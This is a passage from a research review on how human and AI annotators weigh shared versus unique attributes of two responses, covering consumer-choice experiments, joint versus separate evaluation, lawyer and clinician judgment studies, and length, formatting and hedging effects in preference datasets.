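Houston, Sherman and Baker (1989) reported a seemingly opposite result. They gave people pairs of options that shared some features and differed in others. The shared features cancelled out, and people chose based on the unique ones. They gave more weight to the unique features of the option they saw second, so they tended to prefer that option when its unique features were good and reject it when they were bad.

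The usual way to reconcile this with the other experiments is that these pairs contained no alignable differences. Their shared features were identical, so nothing was left to compete with the unique ones. If $d$ is A's total advantage on alignable differences, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the full values of each option's unique attributes, then

$$\text{log-odds of choosing A} = d + \lambda(u_A - u_B)$$

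When $d$ is zero, the same option wins for any λ above zero. If $u_A$ is 2 and $u_B$ is 1, people would choose A 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 62% of the time when λ is 0.5. If B also has an alignable advantage of 0.8, $d$ is −0.8, and A still wins narrowly when λ is 1 but loses when λ is 0.5. In an experiment without alignable differences, the winner alone can therefore show that unique features affect people's choices, but not whether those features keep their full weight.

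So the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But a single λ can't reproduce the order effect, because it treats both options alike. The second option's unique features must have a higher λ than the first's. In annotation, the warfarin warning would then get more credit when the annotator reads Response B last.

The reconciliation also suggests that unique attributes should matter less once alignable differences are present. The choices in Kivetz and Simonson's studies fit this, since one shared attribute usually beat two unique ones. The results fit less well in a study by Xie and colleagues, who asked 86 students to choose between two popcorns, P and Q, where P was better on two alignable attributes and Q on two unique ones. About half the students read that the same company made both popcorns, and in that group 51% preferred Q and 24% preferred P. Among students who read that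 different companies made them, 29% preferred Q and 51% preferred P.

The options had alignable differences in both groups, yet one group favored the option with the better unique attributes. Xie and colleagues argue that when two options seem alike, people look for whatever sets them apart. They tested this by asking 58 students to choose between two hotels that shared either 12 features or 2. The hotel with the better unique attributes attracted 33% of students when the hotels shared 12 features and about 18% when they shared 2, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The article prints 19.7% for the lower figure, but its test statistic matches 5 students out of 28, which is 17.9%.) Even with 12 shared features, two-thirds of students chose the hotel that was better on alignable attributes.

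Lack of competition therefore explains some of the cases in which unique features decide a choice, but not all of them. A better test would take pairs like those of Houston and colleagues, add one alignable difference, and gradually increase its size. The popcorn result matters for preference labels because two responses from one model to the same prompt resemble two products from one company. If the popcorn result holds up, that resemblance would work against the bias. Structure-mapping theory implies the opposite, because similar options have more alignable differences to notice.

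### From shoppers to paid annotators

These experiments differ most from annotation in what "unique" means. Every health club has a driving time, and respondents simply didn't know it for one of the clubs. An annotator can see the whole of Response A and check that it contains no warfarin warning. Any discount caused by unease about unknown values should therefore disappear in annotation, while a discount caused by the difficulty of judging an isolated fact should remain. The experiments with missing values can't measure how much each cause contributes to the effect.

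These studies also described each option briefly, with a few sentences for a college and two figures for a computer. However, Kivetz and Simonson tested sets with four options and four attributes, and found that intransitivity was, if anything, stronger. They expect people to rely more on shared attributes as choices become more complex. This suggests that the effect would be larger for long responses, provided annotators can still tell which parts correspond.

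Length and layout may be harder to compare than the attributes in these experiments, which were often numbers on a common scale. *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* (Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, 2024) reports two online experiments with 954 adults in total. The format of attribute values affected how people divided their attention, and through this how much the surrounding options swayed their choices. Annotators usually see two blocks of text without a word count. They can tell that 350 words is more than 150, but a difference between 300 and 350 may have little effect on their choice.

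Knowledge of the subject would probably protect annotators from this bias, but pay alone is unlikely to, since rewards for accuracy did not help in 1974. The findings of Nam and colleagues suggest that a pharmacist might even give the warfarin warning more weight than the attributes on which the two responses can be compared. A general annotator who works quickly through prompts on many subjects is more like the novices and the people who found their choices easy.

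Rating responses individually may not free annotators from the bias. Kivetz and Simonson had some people rate each option separately, with both on the same page, and inferred each person's preference from the ratings. They tentatively found that people still gave too much weight to the shared attribute, though the effect may have been smaller.

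## Judging two responses together and judging each alone

If the bias comes from comparing, annotators who judge each response alone should give unique attributes more of the weight they deserve. Kivetz and Simonson's rating test couldn't settle this, because people could still see both options. Protocols can differ in what the annotator sees (both responses or one) and how the annotator answers (with a choice or a rating). A choice requires seeing both responses, so studies often change both things at once, and many can't separate the effects.

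### Prices and brand names

Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute–Task Compatibility as a Determinant of Consumer Preference Reversals*, sorted attributes by how easily people can compare them. Price is a "comparable" attribute, because anyone can see that one microwave costs $40 less than another. Brand name is an "enriched" attribute, because shoppers can learn a lot about a product from it but can't easily quantify the difference between two brands. Comparable attributes mattered more when people compared products directly, as in a choice, while enriched ones mattered more when people rated how likely they were to buy each product. This could reverse their preferences. People who chose between microwaves preferred a $139 Goldstar, while people who rated them preferred a $179 Panasonic.

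Every microwave has both a price and a brand, so both differences are alignable. The studies therefore show that ease of comparison matters, which is related to the hypothesis about unique attributes but is a different claim. The warfarin warning is probably at a disadvantage on both counts, since it has no counterpart in Response A and is hard to compare with 200 extra words.

The people who rated the microwaves saw them together, as in Kivetz and Simonson's test. Asking for a rating instead of a choice still shifted the weights they gave the attributes.

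But ratings also depend on context. *The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement* (1996) reports studies in which people judged apartments by monthly rent and distance to campus. Choices and attractiveness ratings put the same two apartments in opposite orders. The order also reversed within the same task, depending on whether the other apartments varied widely in rent and little in distance or the opposite. An annotator who rates responses one at a time still has the rest of the batch in mind, so the range of lengths in that batch could affect how much weight the annotator gives to length.

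### Qualities that need a comparison

Judging alone has a drawback, which Christopher Hsee described using evaluability, or how easily a person can tell whether an attribute's value is good or bad. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine being music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each, and others saw only one.

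Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries (p < 0.001). Students who saw only one offered more for the dictionary in good condition. This second difference was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the change in preference between judging the dictionaries together and judging each alone was clear (p < 0.001). Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad.

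Everyone in this experiment answered in dollars, so a switch between choosing and rating can't explain the reversal. Hsee found another reversal with 112 students who set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One programmer had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the language the job required, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The students reported a much clearer idea of how good the grades were (3.7 on a scale from 1 to 4) than of how much experience the programs represented (2.1). Students who saw only one candidate offered more if that candidate had the high grades, while those who saw both tended to offer more to the experienced one. This time the preference was strong in separate evaluation (p < 0.001) and weak in joint evaluation (p = 0.1). Hsee could also make such reversals appear or disappear by changing how easy an attribute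 was to evaluate.

Length resembles the number of entries because an annotator who reads only Response A may not know whether 350 words is a good length for an answer about ibuprofen. Length should therefore lose influence when people judge responses alone. An annotator who understands the danger can value the warning without a comparison, but one who has never heard of warfarin may undervalue it under either protocol.

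Some errors are much easier to catch when the annotator sees both responses. If the two gave different maximum doses, an annotator who saw both would know that at least one was wrong and might look the figure up. An annotator who saw only one would probably accept its figure. Omissions are also hard to notice in a single response, since nothing in Response A points to a missing warning.

Judging options alone can even make people prefer the plainly worse one. In later experiments by Hsee (1998), people judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when they saw the two sets together. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated this research in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* and described their replication as mostly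 successful. An annotator could similarly underrate a response with 31 useful points and a few harmless slips if they rated it alone.

Side-by-side judgment has its own typical error. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that people who consider two outcomes together overestimate how differently the outcomes will make them feel. Anvari and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in 2021, with mixed results. In the one that replicated, people who considered both outcomes overpredicted the effect on happiness of selling 160 books instead of 80, relative to people who considered one outcome. They did not overpredict when the outcomes differed in kind. In the ibuprofen example, length is a difference in amount and the warning is a difference in kind, so the same pattern in annotators would help A but not B. The pattern may not hold for annotators, though, because predicting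 happiness is a different task from judging text.

### Lawyers who chose and lawyers who scored

The most direct evidence on human annotators comes from law. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers judged documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 realistic tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for jurors. The researchers had prompted the model to produce excellent, good and intermediate work, varying six qualities together, including precision, completeness and nuance, so they had an intended order of quality before any lawyer read the documents.

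Each lawyer alternated between two protocols from task to task. Under one, the lawyer compared the three documents in pairs and chose the better of each pair. Under the other, the lawyer scored each document against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The study produced 1,530 choices and 1,539 rubric scores.

| Measure | Pairwise choice | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
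| Judgments that put the better document ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means a protocol put the three quality levels in exactly the intended order, and 0 means no relation. The gap is far larger on this measure than on single judgments because the researchers first pooled the lawyers' judgments for each task. Each task had about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels. If each of 17 independent votes has a 67% chance of being right, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each vote has a 54% chance.

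The result favours choices over these particular rubrics, and a plain overall rating might have done better or worse than either. On individual rubric criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons between documents of different quality were ties. The rubrics often had no criterion that covered the difference. The lawyers who used the rubrics scored all three documents for a task one after another, so they weren't judging each document in complete isolation.

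The advantage of choosing was smallest among the most senior lawyers. This fits the idea of evaluability, since someone who has read hundreds of briefs has less need of a second brief to judge the first. The evidence is only suggestive, because the results varied widely between lawyers.

### Making the weaker document longer

In this study, the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs, so a lawyer who simply preferred longer documents would have appeared to judge quality almost perfectly. The excellent version was typically about twice as long as the intermediate one.

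Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They kept the excellent document and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent document by the same margin. If the excellent document had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the new version was 1,800. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, which the researchers matched to the same lawyers' earlier choices.

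| Excellent document compared with | Judgments | Preferred it when it was longer | Preferred it when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both combined | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much of the preference went with length, the researchers used a simple model in which $L$ is the contribution of length and $Q$ is the contribution of everything else:

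$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the drop from 70.3% to 43.7% gives $L$ = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for $Q$. The original preference was 20.3 points above chance, so $L$ is about 66% of it. This estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the share that remains after length is 5.8% to 56.5%, which implies a range of about 44% to 94% for the share associated with length.

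Yang and colleagues rightly don't call all of this bias. A longer legal document may cover more exceptions or explain its reasoning more fully, and lawyers should give it credit for that. The new versions also differed from the old ones in more than word count. A language model that has to write 1,800 words instead of 1,000 will probably add some substance, so the "intermediate" document may have improved. The model of the length effect also assumes that extra length helps the excellent document exactly as much as it hurts that document after the reversal, and that nothing else changes.

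In their original choices, the lawyers picked the better document 64.0% of the time when the two were closest in length and 65.7% of the time when their lengths differed most, with no clear trend in between. The lawyers may have responded to which document was longer, but not much to the size of the difference.

The researchers didn't repeat the reversal with rubrics, but the original rubric scores can't have depended much on length, because longer documents were nearly always the better ones and the better document scored higher only 54% of the time. This makes choosing a protocol difficult, since the rubric scores were little affected by length but also missed most of the difference in quality.

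None of this measures the retained weight λ. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, so the study wasn't designed around pairs in which one document made an important point that the other lacked but was weaker elsewhere. Yang and colleagues expect that the advantage of comparison may shrink when quality varies in several directions or when surface cues are less informative about it.

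Other human data show that the protocol matters, but not which protocol is right. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover found that preferences inferred from ratings were inconsistent with those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI annotators. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* A bias in side-by-side judgment would make ratings and rankings disagree, but so would careless ratings or differences in how annotators use a scale.

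### AI judges and a confident tone

AI judges are easier to experiment on than people, because the same model can judge a response alone and beside another with no memory of seeing it before. Tripathi and colleagues tested how much irrelevant features could mislead four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They rewrote responses to be more confident, wordy or flattering without changing the factual claims, including any errors.

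In one experiment, each judge model compared pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench, a standard set of test conversations. The researchers then rewrote the losing response and asked again. The judge switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when it chose between the two, but in only about 9% when it scored each response alone on a scale from 1 to 7. When the researchers rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models to sound more confident, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on pairwise choices, while a ranking based on separate scores changed less.

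A low rate of switching isn't enough to show good judgment, since a judge that gave every response a 5 would never switch. On pairs that followed their instructions equally well, separate scoring produced ties 85–93% of the time, while direct comparison produced them only 2–7% of the time. Ties were the correct result here, because the researchers had told the judges to consider only whether a response followed the formatting instructions. The prompt also told them to ignore length, but wordiness still swayed the pairwise judges, much as Slovic and MacPhillamy's participants kept overweighting the shared dimension after a warning.

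A harder test showed that separate scoring was not merely insensitive. In each pair, one response followed all three formatting instructions and the other broke at least one. Pairwise comparison and separate scoring both usually identified the better response. When the researchers gave the worse response a confident tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed.

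Both responses have a tone, so a difference in how confident they sound is alignable. This irrelevant difference influenced these judges more when they compared responses than when they judged each alone, as the hypothesis predicts for humans. But the experiment doesn't show what happened to the influence of unique attributes, and a language model may produce the same pattern for different reasons.

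### When comparison helps and when it misleads

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that whether an AI judge does better judging two responses together or each alone depends on the kind of pair. The study used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary responses from MT-Bench and 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar. In each adversarial pair, one response follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

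| AI judge | Ordinary, alone | Ordinary, together | Adversarial, alone | Adversarial, together | Adversarial, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |

Every judge did better on ordinary pairs when it saw both responses together than when it rated each alone, but did worse on adversarial pairs. Part of the advantage on ordinary pairs may come from the scoring. When judges rated each response alone, they gave single ratings on ordinary pairs, which can easily tie. On adversarial pairs, the researchers instead used the probabilities the model assigned to each possible rating, which gives finer scores.

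On the adversarial pairs, comparing two responses did 16 points worse than judging each alone with GPT-3.5, but only about 2 points worse with GPT-4o. All of these models are long out of date. Given the trend, a current judge might show little of this effect on the same pairs, though it could still show it on subtler ones.

Jeong and colleagues also asked pairwise judges to explain the strengths and weaknesses of each response before choosing. They read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had accurately described the flaw in the worse response but given it too little weight. People in Kivetz and Simonson's recall test had likewise noticed the attributes they underweighted.

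PREPAIR, the method in the last column, keeps the two jobs apart:

1. The judge analyses Response A without seeing Response B.
2. The judge analyses Response B without seeing Response A.
3. The judge receives both responses with both analyses and picks the better one.

The researchers compared PREPAIR with a version in which the judge wrote the same two analyses with both responses in view. On the adversarial pairs, that version raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 68.0% to 68.7%, while PREPAIR raised it to 78.1%. The gap was larger for GPT-3.5, which scored 37.6% with that version and 54.2% with PREPAIR. For these two judges, most of the improvement came from hiding the other response during the analysis rather than from the format of the analysis. GPT-4o scored 86.2% either way.

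This is the closest these studies come to testing the mechanism, because both versions end with a side-by-side choice. It suggests that an early comparison can distort how a judge assesses each response, and that a later comparison does less harm once the judge has a separate analysis of each. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR stayed within about three points of plain pairwise judging. It requires an extra pass over each response, but a developer can reuse the analysis whenever the same response appears in another pair.

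### A large gain from seeing both

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result to that of the adversarial tests. Its dataset contains 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties, which people rated from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency, tone and knowledge of local customs. Eight AI judges did the same rating task, seeing each response either alone or beside the other response to the same prompt. The researchers inferred each judge's preference from the two grades it gave.

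All eight judges did better when they saw both responses. GPT-4.1 matched the human verdict (a win, a loss or a tie) on 41.7% of pairs when it graded each response alone and on 59.2% when it graded the two together. For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, agreement rose from 45.1% to 58.7%. The grades themselves also came closer to the human grades.

The judges gave ratings in both conditions, which differed only in whether they saw the other response. This matches the design of Hsee's experiments, and evaluability is a natural explanation for the result. It's hard to say whether a paragraph sounds like a native speaker at level 3 or level 4, but easier to say which of two paragraphs sounds more natural. A detailed rubric gave judges some of the same help as a second response. It improved grades about four times as much when judges saw one response as when they saw both, presumably because the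 second response already gave them something to compare against. Showing judges three graded examples alongside a single response also helped, but less than showing them the other response.

However, the human ratings came from people who had seen both responses, so agreement with them can't show that side-by-side labels are sound. If seeing both responses distorted the ratings, an AI judge that saw both and made the same mistake would count as more accurate. The MT-Bench labels have the same weakness, since people gave them by comparing two responses. In the tests where one response definitely broke an instruction, which gives a firmer standard, AI judges did better when they judged each response alone. The two kinds of test also differ in other ways, notably in that researchers built the adversarial pairs to mislead judges.

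### Less noise and different weights

These results stop looking contradictory if comparison does two things at once. It makes small differences easier to detect, which reduces noise, and it changes how much each difference counts. Adding a noise level $s$ to the earlier formula for choices makes it possible to see both effects:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing A} = \frac{d + \lambda(u_A - u_B)}{s}$$

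As before, $d$ is A's advantage on alignable differences, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the full values of A's and B's unique attributes. Suppose annotators who compare responses side by side make judgments with little noise ($s = 0.5$) but give unique attributes half their weight ($\lambda = 0.5$). Annotators who rate each response alone give unique attributes full weight ($\lambda = 1$), but their judgments are much noisier ($s = 2$). Full weight is a generous assumption, since people may misjudge a unique attribute even when they rate a response alone.

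For example, in one pair A is better in every respect, with $d = 1$ and $u_A - u_B = 0.5$. In a second pair, like the two ibuprofen responses, A scores higher on length and layout but B has a more valuable unique attribute, so $d = 1$ and $u_A - u_B = -1.5$. B is better overall in the second pair, by half a point.

| Pair | Right choice, side by side | Right choice, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A better in every respect | 92% | 68% |
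| A longer and tidier, B with the warning | 38% | 56% |

If 80% of a dataset consists of pairs of the first kind, side-by-side labels are right 81% of the time overall and separate ratings only 66%. A developer looking at these averages would choose side-by-side labels and might never notice that they are usually wrong when the two responses have different strengths. Adding annotators would make this worse. With 101 independent judgments of the second pair, the majority would pick B about 90% of the time if annotators rated each response alone, but less than 1% of the time if they compared the two.

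It is also unclear which weights are right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* that it is far too simple to consider joint evaluation more reliable because it offers more information. A user typically sees only one response, so an annotator who rewards A for looking thorough next to B may be rewarding something the user won't experience. This supports rating responses alone when the quality in question is how an answer feels to read. The argument is weak when a response contains a wrong dose, because the user is harmed whether or not they notice the error, and an annotator is more likely to catch it with a second response to check against.

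## What human preference labels reward and what they miss

Most evidence on human annotators comes from existing preference labels. Researchers compare the chosen and rejected responses in thousands of labelled pairs. This shows fairly easily whether annotators reward length and layout. It is harder to show that they give too little weight to unique content such as a warning, because an attribute can also have little effect on the labels if it is rare or if annotators don't notice it or care about it.

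### Lists, bold text and length

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used list-style formatting, that response won 65.5% of the time. Responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time.

These figures are an imperfect measure of what people like, because Skywork combines several datasets and AI models supplied some of its labels. Structured responses may also be better in other ways, since structure is more useful when a response has more content.

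To separate style from content, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote decided the winner. On average across the five features, people slightly disfavored the answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 between having more of it and winning), while the reward model tended to score that answer higher (+0.36).

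Results varied widely between features. People favoured structured answers about as often as the reward models did. People and reward models differed most on jargon and vagueness, where the models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. These people may also have read more carefully than most annotators do, because for four of the five features the researchers required a detailed written justification of every choice and rejected work without one.

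Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in their training data. Jargon is the clearest case. One possible explanation is that jargon often comes with real expertise in ordinary pairs of responses, so a reward model can learn to treat the jargon itself as a sign of quality. People who saw the jargon on its own liked it less than the training labels would suggest.

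The other way is through counting which response scores higher, which makes a weak tendency look strong. In the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 54.4% corresponds to a lead of only 0.18 in score. If a reward model learned exactly this lead for jargon, and two responses differed only in jargon, the one with jargon would always score higher, even though annotators would choose it only about 54% of the time. This may have inflated the reward model's correlation, but it can't explain why the human correlation was negative.

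The controlled pairs are a limited test of alignable attribute bias because their content was meant to be the same, which left no unique attribute to compete with layout. The result for structure shows that people give layout some weight when little else differs, but not whether they would give it too much weight when only one response included a drug warning.

Larger datasets show the same tendencies in ordinary votes. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and unpreferred responses in 49,865 votes by visitors to Arena and in 169,927 verdicts by GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a standard test of how well models follow instructions.

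| Feature | Human votes, preferred | Human votes, unpreferred | GPT-4, preferred | GPT-4, unpreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contains exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger than people's. The difference is clear for bold text and length, but the gap for exclamation marks was larger in the human votes. The comparison is rough because the people and GPT-4 judged responses to different prompts from different models. The human figures also don't separate the effect of format from that of quality. If the better models on Arena also wrote longer answers with more bold text, their responses would win more often even if no voter cared about format.

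The preference for length also varies between datasets. On Arena, preferred responses were 20% longer than unpreferred ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes data in which chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. The best-controlled human evidence on length is probably still Yang and colleagues' test, in which lawyers judged pairs with the lengths reversed.

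Some of this variation probably comes from the responses rather than the annotators. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that structured formatting was common in general Arena data (above 60%) but much less so in PRISM, a dataset about value-laden topics (below 30%). Annotators can't reward lists if neither response contains one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's representation into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Across seven datasets, a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the preference signal.

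This applies even more to caveats. A dataset may contain thousands of pairs that differ in length but only a handful in which only one response has an important warning. Its labels would provide a lot of information about how annotators value length and almost none about how they value the warning, even if every annotator weighed both correctly.

### A smaller reward or a penalty

For caveats and errors, the hypothesis predicts that an attribute found in only one response affects the label in the expected direction, but less than it should. A useful warning in only one response would help that response too little, and a factual error in only one would hurt it too little.

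Suppose two responses are identical except for one addition to Response B. The table gives the chance that an annotator chooses B, given the addition's value to that annotator and how much of its weight it retains.

| Addition to Response B | Full weight (λ = 1) | Half weight (λ = 0.5) | No weight (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning worth +1 | 73% | 62% | 50% |
| An error worth −1 | 27% | 38% | 50% |
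| A hedge worth −0.2 | 45% | 48% | 50% |

If the addition has positive value, no λ between 0 and 1 brings B below 50%. So if annotators choose the version with a caveat only 45% of the time, the caveat must have counted against it. They may think the caveat sounds evasive, take it as a sign that the writer doesn't know the answer, or find it tedious. Discounting would make this penalty smaller, as the last row shows, so alignable attribute bias would slightly help a response whose caveat annotators dislike.

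This test works only when the two responses are otherwise equal. In ordinary data, responses with caveats may also be shorter, plainer or less direct. Suppose B has a warning worth +1 but loses 0.6 on length and layout. With full weight on the warning, the log-odds for B are $-0.6 + 1 = 0.4$, and B wins 60% of the time. With half weight, they are $-0.6 + 0.5 = -0.1$, and B wins only 48% of the time. A researcher who counted caveats in the chosen and rejected responses might conclude that annotators dislike warnings, when annotators actually like warnings but give them too little weight.

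A result near zero is also ambiguous. Annotators might discount the caveat completely, never read it, or see no value in it. Alternatively, half of them might value it and half dislike it.

### Factual errors and a confident tone

Much of the early evidence on errors comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The study used 900 texts, mostly written by models of that time such as Falcon 40B. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The crowdworkers saw two texts at a time but scored each one separately.

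Hosking and colleagues then used Lasso regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the material in the request lowered it much less. Four of the ten types, including harmful content and poor fluency, had a weight of zero, but these were the rarest and occurred in less than 1% of texts. Lasso shrinks all weights towards zero, especially those of rare features, so a zero weight doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harm.

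The low weight of factual errors is consistent with a shrunken effect, since the errors still counted against a text. A simpler explanation is that factual errors take effort to find, and people can't mark a text down for errors they miss. Crowdworkers agreed almost perfectly on whether a text was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) but less well on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). Disagreement among the people who marked the errors would also lower the estimated weight, because the regression would rely on an unreliable record of which texts had errors.

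A second experiment shows that an assertive tone makes errors harder to see. The researchers instructed the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

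This looks like a case of an alignable attribute, tone, crowding out a unique one, but it seems to happen before the annotator weighs the attributes, because someone who believes a confident false claim sees no error to discount. Overall quality ratings also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since people may describe an answer as assertive because they think it is good.

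They also found that people's general impression of a text affects how they judge its errors. As a check on attention, some pairs included a text that answered a different request. The crowdworkers rightly rated it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory than they should have, even though neither quality depends on the request. Any study in which the same people choose a response and rate its accuracy has to account for this effect.

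### Answers that express uncertainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four preference datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. They searched for hedges, such as "I think it's", and phrases of certainty, such as "I'm sure". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, hedged text won 9% less often than plain text.

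Annotators didn't favour phrases of certainty either. These were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and plain statements did best. Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues may help explain this. When 25 people saw the beginning of an answer to a hard trivia question, they chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time, whether it was a plain statement or claimed to be certain. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A plain statement already sounds confident, so adding "I'm certain" makes little difference.

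The difference in the preference data is small, with about 53% of hedged texts on the rejected side. But it suggests that hedging has a negative effect, which a discount on unique attributes can't produce by itself. Annotators may dislike hedging. Models may also hedge more when they don't know the answer, so annotators may have rejected these responses because they were wrong or unhelpful. Zhou and colleagues didn't match the hedged and plain texts for quality, and one of the four datasets was synthetic.

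A hedge also differs from a caveat. "I'm not sure, but ibuprofen might help" expresses doubt about the whole answer and gives the user nothing to act on. "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin without asking a doctor" is a definite statement about one risk. The caveat adds content, while the hedge changes the response's tone, which annotators can easily compare with that of a more confident answer. Annotators might dislike hedges but value warnings, and a count of uncertain phrases would mostly pick up the hedges.

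In Arena, one large source of votes, the effect of more general caution seems closer to zero than to a penalty. *Feedback Forensics* reports that general Arena votes do not actively encourage less harmful responses or responses with ethical considerations, while other datasets do. A strong discount would produce this pattern, but Arena visitors ask their own questions, often about everyday matters where an ethical remark adds nothing. They may have seen such remarks and correctly given them no credit.

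### Clinicians who rated what they chose

Much better evidence on errors and caution comes from medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians from more than 28 countries chose between answers to medical questions without knowing which model had written them. In 5,168 of these, the clinician also scored both answers from −2 to +2 on accuracy, harmlessness and, in most cases, other criteria. Negative scores mean an answer was misleading or unsafe.

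Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 39–46% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Readers can also use their figures to separate ties from comparisons in which the chosen answer scored lower.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Scores equal | Chosen answer scored lower |
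|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

In nearly all of the comparisons without a safety advantage, the two answers tied on harmlessness. When their harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time. When scores differed on the other measures, they chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time and the one that handled uncertainty better 93% of the time. These results make a general dislike of caution unlikely, at least among experts.

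The figures probably make the clinicians look better than they were, though. The same person chose between the answers and scored them, so someone who liked Answer A overall may have scored it higher on everything, as the crowdworkers did in 2023. The scores also leave out any danger the clinician overlooked, so if a clinician missed a drug interaction, the two answers would look tied.

Elhassan and colleagues then measured how well different groups of features predicted the choices, using a pseudo-$R^2$ that is 0 for a model no better than chance and 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551, a group they call surface features reached 0.588, and all features together reached 0.731. They take this as evidence that surface features explain slightly more of the preference than safety does.

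"Surface" is a misleading name for that group, which includes length but also the clinicians' own ratings of how clear and complete each answer was. An answer about ibuprofen that leaves out the warfarin warning is less complete, so credit for the warning could show up as a surface effect. The two groups also overlap heavily. Adding all the other features to a model that already has the safety scores contributes only 0.18, and adding the others to one that already has the surface features contributes about 0.14. So the analysis doesn't show that clinicians gave length too much weight at the expense of safety.

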